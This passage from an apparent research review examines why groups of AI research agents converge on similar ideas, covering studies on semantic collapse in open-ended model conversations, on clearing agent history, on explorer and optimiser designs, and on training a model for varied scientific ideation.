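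Adding agents increased diversity very little. As groups grew from three agents to seven, the Vendi score, a measure of diversity, fell from 1.03 to 0.47 per agent, so the total rose only from about 3.1 to 3.3. Stronger models with more alignment training, which teaches a model to behave as its developers intend, wrote good proposals, but those proposals were more alike. GPT-5.1's proposals stayed in a narrow range however the group was organised.

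Dense communication made groups converge sooner. Groups usually stayed more varied when agents wrote down their ideas before seeing anyone else's, or when they split into subgroups. But subgroups seemed to make one reasoning model, o1-mini, less varied, though the agents' roles also differed in that comparison.

An earlier study, *Exploring Design of Multi-Agent LLM Dialogues for Research Ideation* (2025), found that larger groups, longer discussions and more varied roles each increased diversity. The two studies don't entirely contradict each other on group size, since Chen and colleagues also found that the total rose, but they differ on whether assigning varied expert roles helps.

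Reading each other's results doesn't reliably stop agents from duplicating work. In an example from *Stateless Language Agents*, two agents improving the same program each added the same two features within 13 minutes. For the first feature, one agent had read the shared log only at the start of its session, before the other submitted its work. For the second, one agent had announced its plan, but the other would have seen it only by rereading the right note. The proposed remedy is an adviser that assigns each experiment.

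### Conversations with nothing to discover

In *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026) had three copies of a model talk for 200 to 1,000 rounds with no research task, topic, goal or outside information. Their vocabulary kept growing, but the range of meanings stayed small. In fifteen runs of 1,000 rounds, the text from the second half had an average cosine distance of only 0.19 from the first ten rounds. In a separate comparison, Reddit discussions matched for topic and length ranged more widely than the models' conversations.

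The team tried thirteen remedies, including mixing different models, changing the agents' roles, removing their memory and enlarging the group. None of them reliably restored diversity of meaning. Raising the temperature makes a model's choice of words more random. When the team raised it from 0 to 2, Phi-4 used about 36 times as many different words, but its diversity of meaning within a run fell from 0.15 to 0.02.

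Training one model to produce varied output made separate runs less alike, but only because each run repeated its own nonsense. Random interruptions every 30 rounds didn't help. A single model responding to its own text levelled off in a similar way, so agents agreeing too readily can't be the only cause. Kong and colleagues suspect a feedback loop in which a model picks up whatever dominated the earlier text and makes it more dominant.

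The study tested most of the remedies in only three 200-round runs per model, so it could have missed modest benefits. The agents also had no reason to explore, because they had no question to answer and no way to be wrong. Kong and colleagues say they didn't test whether such systems can produce new knowledge, and they leave open what human input or outside data would change.

One hint comes from product design. In *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity*, when one agent revised its own ideas twice to make them bolder, the ideas became much more alike, with a diversity score of 0.575. The score was 0.739 when people chose the problems and the AI proposed the solutions.

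### Training a model to vary its approach

In *Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science*, Kargupta, Cucerzan and colleagues (2026) had more success with training. Their model wrote a research proposal in up to five steps. At each step it could search the literature, simulate a debate, challenge an assumption, write or stop. For the first three actions, it also chose how far to depart from the obvious. For example, a cautious search used the proposal's own terms, while a bold one looked in distant fields.

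The reward averaged scores for distance from earlier work, feasibility and relevance. Training raised the model's coverage of seven types of research idea from 0.738 to 0.943, equivalent to going from about 5.2 equally common types to 6.6. A version that learned to vary only its temperature reached 0.792.

The scores for feasibility and relevance may have kept this training from ending in nonsense, much as the minimal criterion kept novelty search from wandering into empty space. The model could also read papers during the process, so it wasn't working only from its own text.

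However, each of the 491 test problems was different, so the result shows that the model used more kinds of ideas across many problems, but not that a hundred copies working on one problem would spread out. AI judges compared each proposal, which nobody carried out, with a reconstructed plan for a funded project. They considered the model's proposal more original 56% of the time, but expected it to attract more citations only 30% of the time.

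### Agents with real results can still converge

Kong and colleagues' agents had no results to learn from, but agents with plenty of real experimental results can also converge quickly. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) saw this in *Athanor*. They gave four copies of Claude Opus 5.5 a total of 32 graphics chips and 104 hours to turn a raw language model into a useful assistant. On six kinds of task the agents had never seen, the model's average score rose from 9.2 to 48.2, about the same as the 47.9 scored by the developer's own version.

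Within the first hour, all four agents chose the same public collection of reasoning examples as their main source of training data. It supplied 76% to 87% of the public data in their first mixtures. The first full training runs took more than four hours, so the agents chose the collection before they had any results from those runs.

The agents later tried two alternatives but dropped each after one round of experiments because the scores were lower. They never compared two data sources with everything else held equal. Each alternative had only one round of work behind it and was competing with a recipe that four agents had been improving, much as an untuned Transformer would compete with a refined LSTM. The experimental results may have made the group more confident in a choice that came from the agents' shared training.

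The results also led one agent to a change it hadn't planned. It noticed that its model got stuck repeating itself when always choosing the likeliest next word, as most of the tests required. The usual training didn't fix this, because the practice answers were generated with some randomness and so rarely contained such repetition. The agent removed the randomness from a quarter of the practice answers and rebuilt its set of problems, and its score rose from 49.7 to 57.3. Other agents soon adopted the change. Later, combining models trained by different agents helped raise the best score from 61.7 to 65.5, so a group can converge on one approach and still benefit from having several members.

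### Clearing the history

An agent's own history can also narrow its search. Tan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting*, found that agents made smaller changes as their sessions grew longer, even though a program scored every attempt. One task was to make a piece of code run in fewer clock cycles on a simulated chip. In 532 of 763 turns, agents working alone proposed nothing, almost always because they thought no further progress was possible. One agent declared 1,710 cycles the practical limit and later reached 1,644. A team that periodically cleared its history reached 1,077.

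To test the effect of clearing, Tan and colleagues took searches that had stalled on a programming contest and either continued them or cleared their history. At each clearing, they deleted every conversation and every earlier attempt except the best program. The table shows the average improvement over the next 30 attempts per agent.

| Search | Continued | Cleared |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 1.6% | 4.5% |
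| Four separate agents | 1.9% | 7.0% |
| Four agents that see each other's programs | 1.4% | 9.2% |

Clearing the history also cut the cost by 38% to 49%. The gains varied a lot, though, and each figure comes from only three repeats.

On the chip task, one team had stalled at 1,201 cycles before a clearing. A fresh agent then tried a very different way of reading data. Its first version needed 1,409 cycles and its second only matched the old record, but after it borrowed a trick from another agent's program, the count fell to 1,136. The slow first version was a stepping stone, and the agent might not have kept working on it if it had seen a long history of small improvements.

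Deleting everything except the best program also removes the other stepping stones the search has collected. *Fork-and-Flush* (2026) describes a milder method that clears the conversation but keeps the files. It starts several fresh branches from the same point, lets them run for a while and continues from the best one. On thirteen tasks, this did better than uninterrupted runs with the same amount of computation. *Recovering Wasted Compute in Autoresearch Agents* (2026) argues for more shared memory, because agents often rewrite nearly the same program and a common record reduces this repetition. A fresh start frees an agent from old habits but may also lead it to repeat old failures.

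### Explorers and optimisers

*SwarmResearch* (Virk, Edds and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built from ordinary coding agents that tries to get the benefits of both memory and fresh starts by giving agents different amounts of history. A coordinator reads a summary of every attempt. Explorers begin with an empty conversation and see only the files on their own branch. Optimisers refine a promising solution and inherit the full conversation behind it. The system keeps every branch, so a weaker approach can survive, as it can in quality diversity methods.

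Virk and colleagues argue that agents with a shared memory abandon their own directions as soon as they see a better result. They report that SwarmResearch matched or beat two rival systems on 13 of 15 tasks, although they ran each system only once per task. Its typical change was 3.2 times as large as that of the rival whose agents shared a memory.

In a longer test, the systems had to make a language model generate text faster. After many agents had worked on other approaches, the 23rd agent went back to the original program and made it process several texts at once, which was the most valuable change. The final program was 4.58 times as fast as the plain version, compared with 2.26 times for the shared-memory system, but its accuracy fell from 65.8% to 60.6%.

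Existing software processes texts in batches, so the agent's technique was new to the search but not to the field. The few attempts that seemed new to the field performed poorly. Virk and colleagues acknowledge that their system doesn't make the underlying models more creative. The coordinator has similar tendencies. Unless instructed otherwise, it gives the agents specific ideas and eventually moves them all to the leading approach.

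### What experiments add

Agents can learn things from an experiment that they could not learn by talking to each other, such as the fact that a model keeps repeating itself. But they learn mostly about the idea they tested, so nine agents that all try self-training will learn very little about the other ten families.

Anthropic's directed and undirected teams both had access to real results, but the undirected team still converged, so that access can't explain why the directed team stayed varied. Feedback did make even the narrow search productive, since the undirected team far outperformed the two researchers. To stay spread out, a group also seems to need something that keeps its members testing different things. Anthropic used vague starting points, SwarmResearch uses separate branches, and Station has a supervisor that keeps each agent on its own direction.

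The closed conversations differ from these research groups in too many ways to show how much feedback matters. A better test would give three identical teams the same research problem and starting instructions. One team would receive its real results, another no results, and the third real results attached to the wrong ideas. If only the first team kept finding new directions, the information in the results would explain the difference. If the first and third teams did equally well, any fresh input might be enough, although the random interruptions in Kong and colleagues' study suggest otherwise.
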